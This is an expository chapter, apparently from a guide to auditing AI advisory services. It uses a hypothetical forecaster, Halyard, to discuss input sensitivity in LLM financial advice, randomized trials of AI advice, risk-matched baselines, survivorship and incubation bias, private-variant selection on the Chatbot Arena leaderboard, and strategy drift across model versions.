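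Most financial advice has no single right answer, but an auditor can still check whether it takes the client's circumstances into account. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, invented 1,000 clients and asked four OpenAI models to build a portfolio for each from the same 20 products. They trained a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from the clients' details. For most of the four OpenAI models, the client's stated willingness to take risk accounted for 57 to 88 percent of the predictive weight, and income for very little.

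Ross and Lo summarized this with a concentration index, which squares each input's share of the weight and adds the squares. The index is 1 if one input decides everything and 0.1 if ten inputs matter equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for its allocation to stocks, while GPT-5.4, the newest model they tested, spread the weight more evenly. Letting the models search the web made portfolios more diversified, but for three of the four models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

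Relying so heavily on one answer is risky because people do not answer consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how willing they were to take risk. On a four-level scale, 41 percent changed their answer. The researchers gave seven current models the details of 800 of these households twice, changing only the risk answer.

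For households whose answer changed between the two surveys, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some people may really have changed their minds, because the financial crisis fell between the surveys, but the advice swung similarly for a second group retested after six months without a crisis.

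Bakshi and colleagues also calculated how far an adviser should trust a single answer. The correlation between the two surveys was 0.47, and the clients' other details explained 21 percent of the variation in their answers:

Weight on the answer = (0.47 − 0.21) ÷ (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

If a client's details suggest level 2 and she answers level 3, the best estimate of her true attitude is 2.33. Under the researchers' assumptions, discounting answers this way would shrink the swings by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3.

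Warning the models that the answer was unreliable had a serious side effect. It raised the average recommendation for clients who said they would take no risk from 4 percent in stocks to 22 percent, which arguably overrides what they asked for. Having the models ask a clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test where the client then corrected a mistaken answer, the question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9. Halyard's auditor should therefore let the test clients answer follow-up questions, because a test limited to one message would penalize a service that asks good ones.

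### Accounts with real money

Robo-advisers are automated services that ask a customer a few questions and manage a portfolio for them. An auditor can open an account with each one, give them all the same answers, deposit real money and record the statements. The American firm Condor Capital tracks robo-advisers this way in its Robo Report.

An audit that uses a real account needs few rules for interpreting advice, because the service makes the trades itself. The account statements include the service's fees, the prices it actually got, and any cash it left uninvested. The auditor only has to leave the risk settings unchanged and adjust for deposits and withdrawals.

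The drawback is the small number of clients. Depositing $5,000 with each of twenty services ties up $100,000 and covers only one client profile. A good result for a cautious 60-year-old may not apply to a 30-year-old. Because Halyard only gives advice, its auditor would also have to place the trades by hand, but could cover more profiles by tracking most of the portfolios on paper, without investing real money.

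### Risk-matched baselines

Most of the difference between two clients' returns will come from how much they hold in shares, which is a poor guide to the quality of the advice. Suppose Halyard puts a cautious client 30 percent in shares, and the portfolio gains 10 percent in a year when the stock market gains 20 percent and cash earns 4 percent. The portfolio trails the stock market by 10 percentage points, but it beats an equally cautious mix of 30 percent index fund and 70 percent cash, which would have gained 8.8 percent, by 1.2 points.

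A risk-matched baseline is a cheap mixture of an index fund and a safe asset with about the same risk as the recommended portfolio. When the portfolio is riskier than the market, the baseline borrows at the safe rate to hold more of the index. The yearly gap between them is approximately:

Risk-matched gap = (portfolio's Sharpe ratio − market's Sharpe ratio) × portfolio's yearly volatility

Hulbert Ratings' *Investment Newsletter Performance* measures risk as the standard deviation of monthly returns, which the auditor multiplies by √12 to get a yearly figure. Hulbert Ratings reports that one portfolio from the newsletter BuySellDoNothing.com gained 12.9 percent a year from September 2017 to January 2026, against 14.3 percent for the US stock market. The portfolio's monthly volatility was 5.81 percent, against 4.79 percent for the market, and its Sharpe ratio was 0.58, against 0.74. Multiplying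 the difference in Sharpe ratios by the portfolio's yearly volatility gives a risk-adjusted gap of (0.58 − 0.74) × 5.81 × √12, or about −3.2 points a year.

Jaffe and Mahoney (1998) found that the shares recommended by newsletters Hulbert followed did not, taken together, beat appropriate benchmarks. Volatility is an imperfect measure of risk because a strategy's returns can stay steady for years while its risk of a sudden large loss grows.

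### What the customer would have done anyway

A shop owner follows Halyard's advice to open earlier, and her profit rises by 10 percent. It might have risen by the same amount, or by 15 percent, without the advice. Nobody can observe the same shop with and without the advice, a limitation called the counterfactual problem.

Comparing customers who followed the advice with those who ignored it doesn't solve the problem, because the two groups already differed. A trial by Luettgau and colleagues, mostly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows this. In the trial, 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

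After two to three weeks, the trial found no detectable difference in well-being between the two groups as a whole. People who followed the advice reported larger gains than people who did not, which would have looked like success without a control group. But 59.5 percent of the hobby group, which served as the control, also said they had followed some advice, and those people had gained at least as much. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated, or more inclined to give researchers a pleasing answer.

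Asking people which advice they like has the same weakness. Participants in *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) preferred language models' advice on well-being to human advice, even though they could often tell that an AI had written it. That preference is useful to a company selling the advice, but it doesn't show that the advice improved anyone's life.

The auditor can fix this by assigning access at random. If Halyard has 2,000 people on a waiting list, the auditor can offer access to 1,000 of them now and the rest in a year. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is an effect of access. The auditor has to compare everyone offered access, including those who never used it, with everyone who was not. If the offer raises average savings by $120 and 60 percent of people follow the advice, the average gain is $200 per follower,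 provided the offer had no effect on anyone else.

### AI advice for Kenyan entrepreneurs

Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested business advice in this way with 640 owners of small firms in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2024). Half got free access on WhatsApp to an assistant built on GPT-4, which answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The others received a standard business guide, so that both groups got some help and neither had more reason to exaggerate its results. The researchers surveyed everyone three times before the trial and four times in the two months after it began, and combined revenue and profit into one index.

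On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. The estimated gain was 0.05 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval: −0.06 to 0.16). The researchers had also planned to compare businesses that were doing well before the trial with those that were not. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version of the study, reports that the assistant made the weaker half do nearly 10 percent worse and may have made the stronger half do more than 15 percent better.

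The two halves asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The weaker businesses tended to choose generic suggestions, such as cutting prices and buying advertising. The stronger ones found more specific changes, such as backup power for blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and surveys, so it is less certain than the difference in performance.

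An expert who read only the assistant's messages would have missed this difference. The auditor should therefore name the customer groups in advance and report results for each. The owners reported their own revenue and profit, and two months may be too short for some business decisions to pay off.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

One of the strongest recent trials tested AI advice to medical staff at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, provide much of the care there. The researchers randomly gave 52 officers a GPT-4o tool that checked their notes during each consultation and suggested diagnoses and treatments. Another 51 worked without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

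The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

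The adjustment reversed the direction of the result. This could happen because the researchers randomized officers and the patients were spread unevenly. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. An auditor who chose the adjustment after seeing the data could have reported either a slight harm or a sizable benefit.

The tool did improve the officers' work. Experts reviewed 2,000 consultations, and the odds that they approved of the recorded treatment plan were 71 percent higher in the AI group. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of almost the same tool in the same network, covered 39,849 visits and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Staff of the clinics and of OpenAI, which made the underlying model, co-wrote the study. Neither result shows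 that patients recovered more often.

Part of the explanation may be that officers often did not take the advice. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and rated about 92 percent of its outputs mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases and ignored it in 23.2 percent. The experts thought the officers were justified in their decisions about whether to follow the advice in 28.4 percent of cases.

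Serious outcomes are also rare in primary care. The trial recorded 6 deaths and 27 hospital admissions, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Few auditors could run a trial that large for every AI adviser. They can measure the quality of decisions instead, but they should name the main outcome in advance and report it first. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* puts the better decisions in its headline and the result for patients only in the text below.

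### What a forecast is worth to one user

Sometimes advice amounts to a yes-or-no precaution, and the auditor can then estimate its value from a record of forecasts, without a trial. Meteorologists use a simple method called the cost-loss model. A user can pay a cost C to avoid a loss L. If the probability of the bad event is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the precaution is worth buying when:

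p > C ÷ L

Suppose a café loses $1,000 whenever a delivery arrives late, and can order a backup for $200. It should order the backup when the chance of a late delivery is above 20 percent. The café could use forecasts from Halyard or from a rival for 100 deliveries, 50 of which arrive late.

| | Halyard | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts | 10% for 20 deliveries, 2 of them late | 40% for 80 deliveries, 32 of them late |
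| Higher forecasts | 60% for 80 deliveries, 48 of them late | 90% for 20 deliveries, 18 of them late |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Cost of backups | $16,000 | $20,000 |
| Losses from late deliveries | $2,000 | $0 |
| **Total cost to the café** | **$18,000** | **$20,000** |

Both services have the same Brier score, and both are calibrated, meaning that 60 percent of the deliveries given a 60 percent chance of arriving late did arrive late, and likewise for the other probabilities. But the rival's forecasts never fall below 20 percent, so the café orders a backup every time, which would have cost the same $20,000 without any forecast. Halyard identifies 20 deliveries that are safe enough to go without a backup, which saves the café $2,000.

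For a neighboring restaurant whose backup costs $800, the threshold is 80 percent and the ranking reverses. Halyard's forecasts never reach 80 percent, so the restaurant never orders a backup and loses $50,000. With the rival's forecasts, it orders 20 backups for $16,000 and loses $32,000 on the other late deliveries, for a total of $48,000.

The Brier score is closely related to an average over all such users. Imagine many users whose ratios of C to L are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a forecast of q. If the event happens, those with ratios above q have taken no precaution, and each loses L when C would have been enough. If it doesn't happen, those with ratios below q have paid C for nothing. Compared with perfect foresight, the average extra cost, as a fraction of L, is:

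(1 − q)² ÷ 2 if the event happens, q² ÷ 2 if it does not

This is exactly half the squared gap in the Brier score. Two services with equal Brier scores are therefore equally valuable to this population of users as a whole, but their value to an individual user can differ greatly.

The model holds only if the precaution always works and the user cares only about the average cost. If a backup prevents only half of the loss, the café should replace L with $500, which raises its threshold to 40 percent. If a single $1,000 loss could bankrupt a café, it should order backups at lower probabilities than the formula gives.

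A service that gives only the advice "order a backup" has chosen a probability threshold for its customers, and that threshold will be wrong for many of them. Halyard's auditor can ask for the probability as well, and publish the savings for several ratios of C to L, such as 0.05, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so that customers can look up the ratio closest to their own.

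## Failed, withdrawn and unpublished systems

Suppose a company launches 64 AI advisers that pick shares at random, and at the end of each year it closes the half that earned less. After six years one adviser remains. If the advisers' yearly returns vary around the market's with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the survivor will on average have beaten the market by about 3.6 points a year, but its expected advantage in the seventh year is zero.

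An auditor could record every one of the survivor's trades live, score them correctly and find nothing wrong. A random adviser has only a 1 in 64 chance of finishing in the better half six times in a row, but the company started with 64 advisers and kept the better half each time, so it was certain to end up with one that had. The survivor's record is misleading because it leaves out the other 63.

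### Closures and mergers

Survivorship bias can change the recorded performance of a whole industry. Swedroe's *How Survivorship Biases Happen* describes a calculation by Lipper, a fund data company. The 568 American stock funds that existed in 1986 returned 13.4 percent that year. By 1996, the 1986 figure had risen to 14.7 percent because 24 percent of the funds had disappeared and the new calculation included only those that remained.

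A fund company can liquidate a weak fund and return the money, or merge it into a stronger fund and keep only the stronger one's record. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers monthly data on 2,071 American stock funds from 1962 to 1995. By the end of that period, 725 of the funds had disappeared, including 417 through mergers and 258 through liquidation. The liquidated funds had trailed other funds with the same objective by an average of 0.45 percentage points a month, and the merged funds by 0.19 points. An auditor who looked only for liquidations would find the group with the worst results but overlook most of the funds that disappeared.

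Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, avoided survivorship bias by tracking the funds that existed at the end of 1976 from then on. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to work out what its investors received. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, reports their estimate of the bias as 0.71 to 0.91 percentage points a year.

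The bias depends on the length of the record. Carhart and colleagues built every sample of a given length from their data, first with survivors only and then with all funds. The table shows the average yearly return relative to funds with the same objective.

| Length of sample | Survivors only | All funds | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.31% | 0.24% | 0.07 points |
| 10 years | 0.78% | 0.12% | 0.66 points |
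| 20 years | 1.02% | 0.08% | 0.94 points |
| 30 years | 1.25% | 0.21% | 1.04 points |

Survivorship bias grows with the length of the sample because companies usually judge a fund on several years of results. Suppose a company closes any fund whose last two years add up to a large loss. A surviving fund's return in the final year of the sample has been tested once, together with the year before. Its return in an earlier year has been tested twice, once with the year before and once with the year after. A longer sample contains a larger share of returns that were tested twice. If the company judged each year separately, every return would be tested once and the bias would be the same for any length.

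Closures can also make results look more consistent than they are. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues showed in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (1992) that this can happen when some funds are more volatile than others. Suppose volatile funds randomly beat or trail the market by 20 points each year, stable funds randomly beat or trail it by 2 points, and any fund that trails by 20 points closes. After two years, every surviving volatile fund has beaten the market by 20 points twice. Among the survivors, the best funds in the first year are therefore also the best in the second, even though no manager had any skill.

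Carhart and colleagues found instead that leaving out the dead funds in their data made performance look less consistent, probably because companies tended to close funds after several bad years, which removed the repeat losers. An auditor therefore can't correct a record that includes only survivors without knowing how the companies decided what to close.

### Private trials and backfill

Some funds fail before the public has heard of them. In a practice called incubation, a fund company starts several small funds with its own money, runs them privately for a few years, then opens some to the public and closes the others. According to *Watch out for fairy tale returns*, from the Darden School of Business, companies incubated almost a quarter of new American mutual funds between 1996 and 2005. One firm started about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30 percent. After that fund opened to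 the public, investors put more than $2 billion into it, and its results were mediocre.

When an incubated fund opens, its private returns usually enter the commercial databases along with its later ones. Adding earlier results after they are known to be good is called backfill. In *Does Alpha Really Matter?*, Evans (2009) identified successful incubated funds by the gap between their starting date and their first report to the databases. Most unsuccessful ones never reported, but American law required them to file accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Evans recovered their returns from those filings.

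The funds that companies opened had earned over 13 percentage points a year more than those they closed. After adjusting for risk, Evans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. The companies seem to have chosen which funds to open based on raw returns.

*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk, but only until they opened to the public. Researchers had often tried to remove backfilled results by excluding very small funds. Evans found that this did not work, and that they should instead exclude a fund's early years or all results from before it received its ticker symbol.

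Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many of the incubated funds companies opened to the public had previously done worse than ordinary funds. Companies tended to open these in categories that were attracting a lot of money. Subsidies may also have improved a fund's private record. *Star Creation*, a legal critique of incubation, notes that some companies subsidized their private funds and withdrew the subsidy after the public could invest.

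Halyard's company could do all of this with forecasts. It could run ten variants privately for a year, with more computing time per question than customers get, and launch the one with the best Brier score. Every forecast would be live, and a published hash could prove its date. The launch record would still be biased, because the company chose the variant after seeing the outcomes.

### Systems that stop reporting

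A hedge fund can stop reporting returns to a database without closing. Crestmont Research's *Burying the Survivorship Myth* cites two studies in which more funds stopped reporting because they had done well and no longer wanted new investors than because they had failed. If those studies are right, some of the missing returns are better than average.

The direction of the bias depends on the size of the gains and losses as well as the number of funds on each side, because a collapse can be much larger than a success. One fund that goes on to trail the average by 40 points outweighs nine that each go on to beat it by 2. Suppose a fund gains 1 percent a month for two years, then loses 40 percent and closes. If its manager stops reporting just before the loss, the database shows a gain of 27 percent, while someone who invested at the start has lost 24 percent.

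An auditor can keep Halyard's record going without the company's cooperation by subscribing like any other customer. An auditor who relies on files from the company needs that cooperation and should publish the date of the last file.

### How failures can look too bad

Adding the failures back into the data can create the opposite error. Suppose the results of the company's 64 random advisers vary more, so that each adviser beats or trails the market by 10 points every year. The company closes the 32 that trailed in the first year and runs the rest for a second. The table shows three ways to calculate the advisers' average performance.

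| Method | Results | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Average the records of the 32 survivors | 16 records of +10 and 16 of 0 | +5 points a year |
| Average the records of all 64 advisers | 32 records of −10, 16 of 0 and 16 of +10 | −2.5 points a year |
| Average all the advisers running in each year, then average the years | 0 in both years | 0 |

The first result is ordinary survivorship bias. The second result is too low because only advisers that were lucky in their first year got a second year, and half of them fell back to zero. The unlucky ones had no second year in which their luck might change.

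Linnainmaa calls this reverse survivorship bias and estimated it using 2,599 American funds that started in 1984 or later. The average manager trailed the market by 0.71 points a year, measured fund by fund and adjusted for market risk. In Linnainmaa's model, the average manager's true skill was 0.05 points above the market, so the bias was 0.76 points, about as large as many estimates of ordinary survivorship bias. The estimate assumes that a manager's skill never changes. In the published version, Linnainmaa (2013) concluded that most funds still fell short, but about 12 percent had a true advantage of more than 2 points a year after fees.

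None of this changes what investors earned. Someone who divided their money equally among all the funds open each year would get the result in the table's third row. An auditor can use that method to report how customers did, but to judge whether a closed system had any skill, the auditor must allow for the chance that its company closed it after a run of bad luck.

### A newsletter record that kept the failures

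*Market Timing Ability and Volatility Implied in Investment Newsletters' Asset Allocation Recommendations* (Graham and Harvey, 1994) used unusually complete data on 237 newsletter strategies between June 1980 and December 1992. The data supplier, which the paper does not name, received the newsletters by mail, dated each recommendation by its arrival and deleted no records when a newsletter closed. Only 13 strategies lasted the whole period, so a study limited to those would have left out 224.

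Each strategy was a set of recommendations for dividing money between shares and cash. Graham and Harvey took the last recommendation of each month and followed it until the newsletter changed or withdrew it. They deducted half a percent of any amount moved. They compared each strategy with a risk-matched baseline of the S&P 500 index and cash over the same months.

Two hundred of the 237 strategies (84 percent) earned less than their baselines. An equal investment in all the strategies would have earned 10.9 percent a year after costs, 1.5 percentage points less than its baseline. Some strategies did much worse, including one from the *Elliott Wave Theorist* that lost 14.8 percent a year from December 1985 while the stock market rose strongly.

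The adviser Bob Nurock had seven strategies in the data. One gained 22.5 percent a year from 1980, compared with 15.8 percent from holding the S&P 500 over the full period. Another lost an average of 11.8 percent a year from its start. A subscriber who saw only the first strategy's record would have had a poor idea of Nurock's advice as a whole, even though that record was accurate.

Graham and Harvey also tested the effect of keeping only strategies with more than four years of recommendations. They thought this might introduce survivorship bias, but the average return only fell from 10.9 to 10.7 percent. The rule removed many of the best strategies as well as many of the worst. It also removed every strategy that entered the data after January 1989, regardless of performance.

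Counting only survivors does not always inflate an average. An auditor who subtracted 1 percentage point a year, the survivorship bias found in long samples of mutual funds, would have understated these newsletters' performance. Graham and Harvey could check this only because their supplier had kept data on the newsletters that failed.

### Private variants on an AI leaderboard

AI developers can produce new variants of a model far more cheaply than a fund company can start funds. The best-documented dispute about unpublished variants concerns Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The votes measure people's preferences and are weak evidence of forecasting skill, but a developer could withhold poor results from a forecasting leaderboard in the same way.

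*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models. It found that Arena let some developers test several unreleased variants under anonymous names and publish a score only for the model they released. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March. The study found no private tests by universities. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that Arena showed its model to visitors less often than rival models.

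To see how much a developer could gain, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit noise by testing many copies and publishing only the best score. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. With margins that wide, the best score from 27 identical models would on average be about 20 points too high.

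The size of the effect in practice is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objected that the simulation combined the gain from choosing a better variant, which is a legitimate use of testing, with the gain from luck, which is the only part that is a bias. In its own simulation, Arena found a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The bias shrinks further as new votes arrive after the release.

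Fresh votes should give the released model a fair score, which may be all a customer choosing a model today needs. They do not show how reliably a developer makes good models. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, was disappointed that Arena's first reply did not address this, because the hidden scores would help people see how well each company was doing.

Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 public models had, without any announcement, almost stopped appearing in comparisons, while Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Anyone can download about 64 percent of those 205 models. A retired model's score comes only from votes comparing it with models available before it was retired, so the score becomes harder to compare with those of newer models.

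Arena has since changed some of its rules. In May 2025 the company, then called LMArena, adopted a policy of keeping a public list of retired models (LMArena, 2025). It also began marking a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, until the released model received 2,000 new votes. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), nobody can stop the test of a released model once it starts, and Arena publishes the score. The developer of an unreleased model gets the score privately and can withdraw the model at any time. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time.

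A developer can gain from entering several bots in a contest even if the organizer publishes every entry. Metaculus's spring 2026 contest ranked 173 bots. If the ranking were pure luck, a developer with one bot would have a 6 percent chance of reaching the top ten, while a developer with ten bots would have about a 46 percent chance of placing at least one there. The developer with ten bots could then advertise the successful one without mentioning the other nine. An auditor can correct for the number of attempts only if the organizer records which entries belong to the same developer.

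### Enrollment and a permanent list

The auditor can prevent most of these problems by enrolling a system before its results exist and counting everything from that date on. A company may still test a hundred variants privately and enroll the best one. But the chosen variant starts with an empty record, so any luck it had in the private tests doesn't count. The table gives a rule for each way results can go missing.

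| Event | Rule for the auditor |
|---|---|
| The company supplies results from before enrollment | Leave them out of the record |
| The company enrolls several variants | Publish all their results under the company's name |
| The company closes a system | Keep its results for the period it ran, and score its remaining forecasts as they resolve |
| The company merges a system into another product | Follow the customers into the new product, and keep the old record under the old name |
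| The company stops supplying results | Continue through ordinary paid accounts, or publish the date and the last known result |

Companies with several products also need a rule about which results they can advertise. The CFA Institute's GIPS standards require an investment firm to group its clients' accounts into composites, each containing all the accounts that follow a similar strategy. The firm must put every fee-paying account it has discretion to manage into at least one composite, so it cannot show only its best accounts. A composite's return is the average of its accounts' returns, weighted by account size. The firm starts by reporting at least five years of results, or all results since the composite began if it is newer, and adds a year at a time until it has at least ten.

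Suppose Halyard's company sells four versions of a cautious portfolio service, and customers follow each with a different amount of money.

| Version | Customers' money | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 12% |
| B | $20 million | 8% |
| C | $30 million | 3% |
| D | $40 million | −7% |

The composite return is (10 × 12 + 20 × 8 + 30 × 3 − 40 × 7) ÷ 100, or 0.9 percent, but the company would like to advertise version A's 12 percent. The company could avoid the rule by defining version A as a separate strategy after seeing the results, so the auditor should approve the groups at enrollment.

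The GIPS standards also require a firm to keep a discontinued composite on its list of strategies for at least five years after it ends. Five years is too short for long-range forecasts. If the company retires in 2027 the version of Halyard that made the 2036 fusion forecast, it could drop that version from the list in 2032 under the same rule, four years before anyone can score the forecast. An entry needs only a name, an owner, starting and closing dates, the reason for closing and a link to the scores, so the auditor can easily keep it permanently.

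## Model updates and strategy drift

After five years, Halyard's track record covers ten versions. A new subscriber gets the tenth and will have the eleventh within six months. The auditor has to decide whether to report the record of the current version, the product or the company.

### Version, product and company

| Unit | What it covers | Halyard's record after five years | What a buyer can learn |
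|---|---|---|---|
| Version | One fixed combination of model, prompts, tools and data sources | About 250 forecasts and six recommendations | How good that particular system was |
| Product | Every version sold under the Halyard name | 2,500 forecasts and 60 recommendations | What a subscriber received over the five years |
| Company | Every product the company has sold, including closed ones | Halyard's record and those of its other products | How reliably the company builds and updates good systems |

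A bank whose contract guarantees it one version for a year needs that version's track record. A household that will stay subscribed through several updates may care more about the product's record across versions. The company's record matters most to someone considering a new product with no record of its own.

A product's overall record can hide a bad update. Suppose each of Halyard's first nine versions beat the market's Brier score by 0.010, and the tenth is worse than the market by 0.030. Over all 2,500 forecasts, Halyard is still ahead by 0.006, although the version now on sale is its worst. The auditor should therefore label every forecast with its version. Without the labels, readers can calculate the combined score but not the score of each version.

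Fund investors have a similar problem dividing credit between a manager and the firm. Baks (2002), in *On the performance of mutual fund managers*, estimated that the manager contributes 10 to 50 percent of a fund's abnormal return and the fund contributes the rest. According to Emory Report, Baks followed 2,086 managers of American stock funds from 1992 to 1999, and few of them beat their benchmarks everywhere they worked. Halyard's company likewise adds prompts, tools and data to a model it may have bought, so a good record is not necessarily due to the model.

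### How analysts detect drift in funds

Strategy drift is a change in what a manager or system does while the name and the record run on. Sharpe (1992), in *Asset Allocation*, showed how to detect it from a fund's returns alone. The method, called style analysis, looks for the mixture of index funds that best imitates the fund:

Rₜ = b₁F₁ₜ + b₂F₂ₜ + … + bₙFₙₜ + eₜ

Here Rₜ is the fund's return in month t, and each F is the return on one class of assets, such as small American companies or long-term government bonds. The weights b describe the fund's style, and e is the part of the return not accounted for by the weighted mix of asset classes. The analyst chooses the weights that make e vary as little as possible, while keeping each weight between 0 and 100 percent and their sum at 100 percent.

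Without the constraints, a regression can estimate holdings that the fund could not have had. Sharpe analyzed 60 months of returns from a Vanguard fund that bought only shares and never bet against anything. An ordinary regression put 110 percent of the fund in value stocks (those with a low price relative to the company's book value) and minus 70 percent in medium-term government bonds. With the constraints, the estimate was about 70 percent value stocks and 30 percent small companies. It still explained 92 percent of the monthly variation in returns, compared with 95 percent for the unconstrained estimate.

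The mixture also gives the auditor a baseline. If value stocks gain 2 percent in a month and small companies gain 1 percent, the Vanguard fund's style alone would earn 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1, or 1.7 percent. If the fund actually earned 1.5 percent, it lost 0.2 percentage points through its choice of individual shares. Sharpe estimated each month's style from the previous 60 months, so the baseline was fixed before the result.

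Repeating the analysis month by month shows drift. Fidelity's Magellan Fund moved from small companies toward large, fast-growing ones during the 1980s. By the end of the decade it held about $14 billion, which made it hard to invest much in very small companies.

This method would be too slow for Halyard. A 60-month window would cover all ten versions and produce an average of their styles. Fortunately, the auditor can see each recommended portfolio, and can use a method based on holdings instead. Wermers (2012), in *A Matter of Style*, ranked every share from 1 to 5 on company size, on book value relative to price, and on recent returns. A change in a fund's average rank is its total drift, which has two parts:

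Total drift = passive drift + active drift

Passive drift is the change that would have happened if the manager had not traded. Suppose a portfolio is split equally between a company with a size rank of 2 and one with a rank of 4, so the average is 3. The smaller company then grows to rank 3, which raises the average to 3.5 if the two holdings stay equal in value. The manager sells that company and buys one with a rank of 5, which raises the average to 4.5. The total drift is 1.5, of which 0.5 is passive and 1.0 is active.

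An AI service can drift in both ways too. A new model or prompt is an active change by the company. But Halyard's answers can shift even when the version stays the same, because its search tool finds different news.

### Whether drift harms results

The evidence from funds is mixed. Wermers ranked funds by their active drift over three years. The tenth that drifted most later beat the tenth that drifted least by about 3 percentage points a year before costs and 1.6 after. Managers with good records of picking shares also tended to drift more, so drift may partly reflect skilled managers finding bargains outside their usual area.

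*Investment Style Volatility and Mutual Fund Performance* (Brown, Harlow and Zhang, 2021) also used holdings but found that funds with steadier styles performed significantly better after adjusting for risk, the opposite of Wermers's result. The results may differ because Wermers ranked funds only by the drift that came from trading, while the 2021 paper measured all movement in a fund's style.

CFA Institute (2017) summarizes a study of small-company funds that held an average of 27 percent of their assets in medium-sized and large companies, more than the 20 percent that American rules allowed. The study found neither a benefit nor a reward for the extra risk.

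An auditor should report drift without treating it as a fault. Drift means the old results came from a different strategy, and a customer who chose a cautious service may be unhappy with a bold one even if it earns more.

Poor results can also cause drift. *On Mutual Fund Investment Styles* (Chan, Chen and Lakonishok, 1999) found that funds with poor past performance were more likely to change their styles. If Halyard's company replaces a version after an unlucky six months, the next version will probably look better even if it is no more skilled.

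### New names and new benchmarks

A fund can attract more money by changing its name without changing its strategy. *Changing Names with Style* (Cooper, Gulen and Rau, 2005) studied funds that adopted a name suggesting a currently popular style. Over the following year, their inflows exceeded expectations by an average of 28 percent of their assets, although their performance did not improve. The extra inflows were similar whether or not a fund's holdings matched its new name.

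Funds can also change the benchmark they compare their past returns with. *Moving the Goalposts*, by Mullally and Rossi, found that American funds add indexes with low past returns and drop those with high ones, which makes their own past returns look better. In *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, Mullally and Rossi propose that regulators require funds to compare past returns only with the benchmark they cited at the time.

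Both findings apply to Halyard. The auditor should give each version an identifier that never changes, even if the version is renamed. If the audit switches its baseline from market prices to base rates in 2029, the 2028 forecasts should still be compared with market prices.

### The GIPS tests for moving a record

Provision 1.A.32 of the CFA Institute's GIPS standards allows a firm that hires a fund manager to advertise the manager's results from a previous employer, but only if the move passes four tests. The table shows the equivalent tests for an AI service.

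| GIPS test | Equivalent for a new version of an AI service |
|---|---|
| The new firm employs "substantially all of the investment decision makers" | The same model weights, which are the numbers that training produced |
| The decision-making process remains "substantially intact and independent" | The same prompts, tools and data sources, and the same method of combining answers |
| The new firm has records to support the performance | A dated log of every forecast, with the exact model, prompts, tool settings and sources |
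| There is "no break in the track record" | Continuous answers to the auditor's questions before, during and after the change |

If the move passes all four tests, the firm may link the old and new results into one record. If the move passes the first three but leaves a gap in the record, Provision 1.A.33 lets the firm show the results from before and after the gap, but it must present them separately.

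The tests require judgment even when applied to human managers. In one case from CFA Institute's *Q & A Database*, a manager had made every investment decision but relied on a research department and a trading desk that did not move to the new firm. In an older CFA Institute case, three members of a six-person team moved. Under both answers, the new firm must decide whether the people who moved were "substantially all" of the decision makers. A company that keeps the same language model but loses its news supplier is in a similar position to the manager in the first case.

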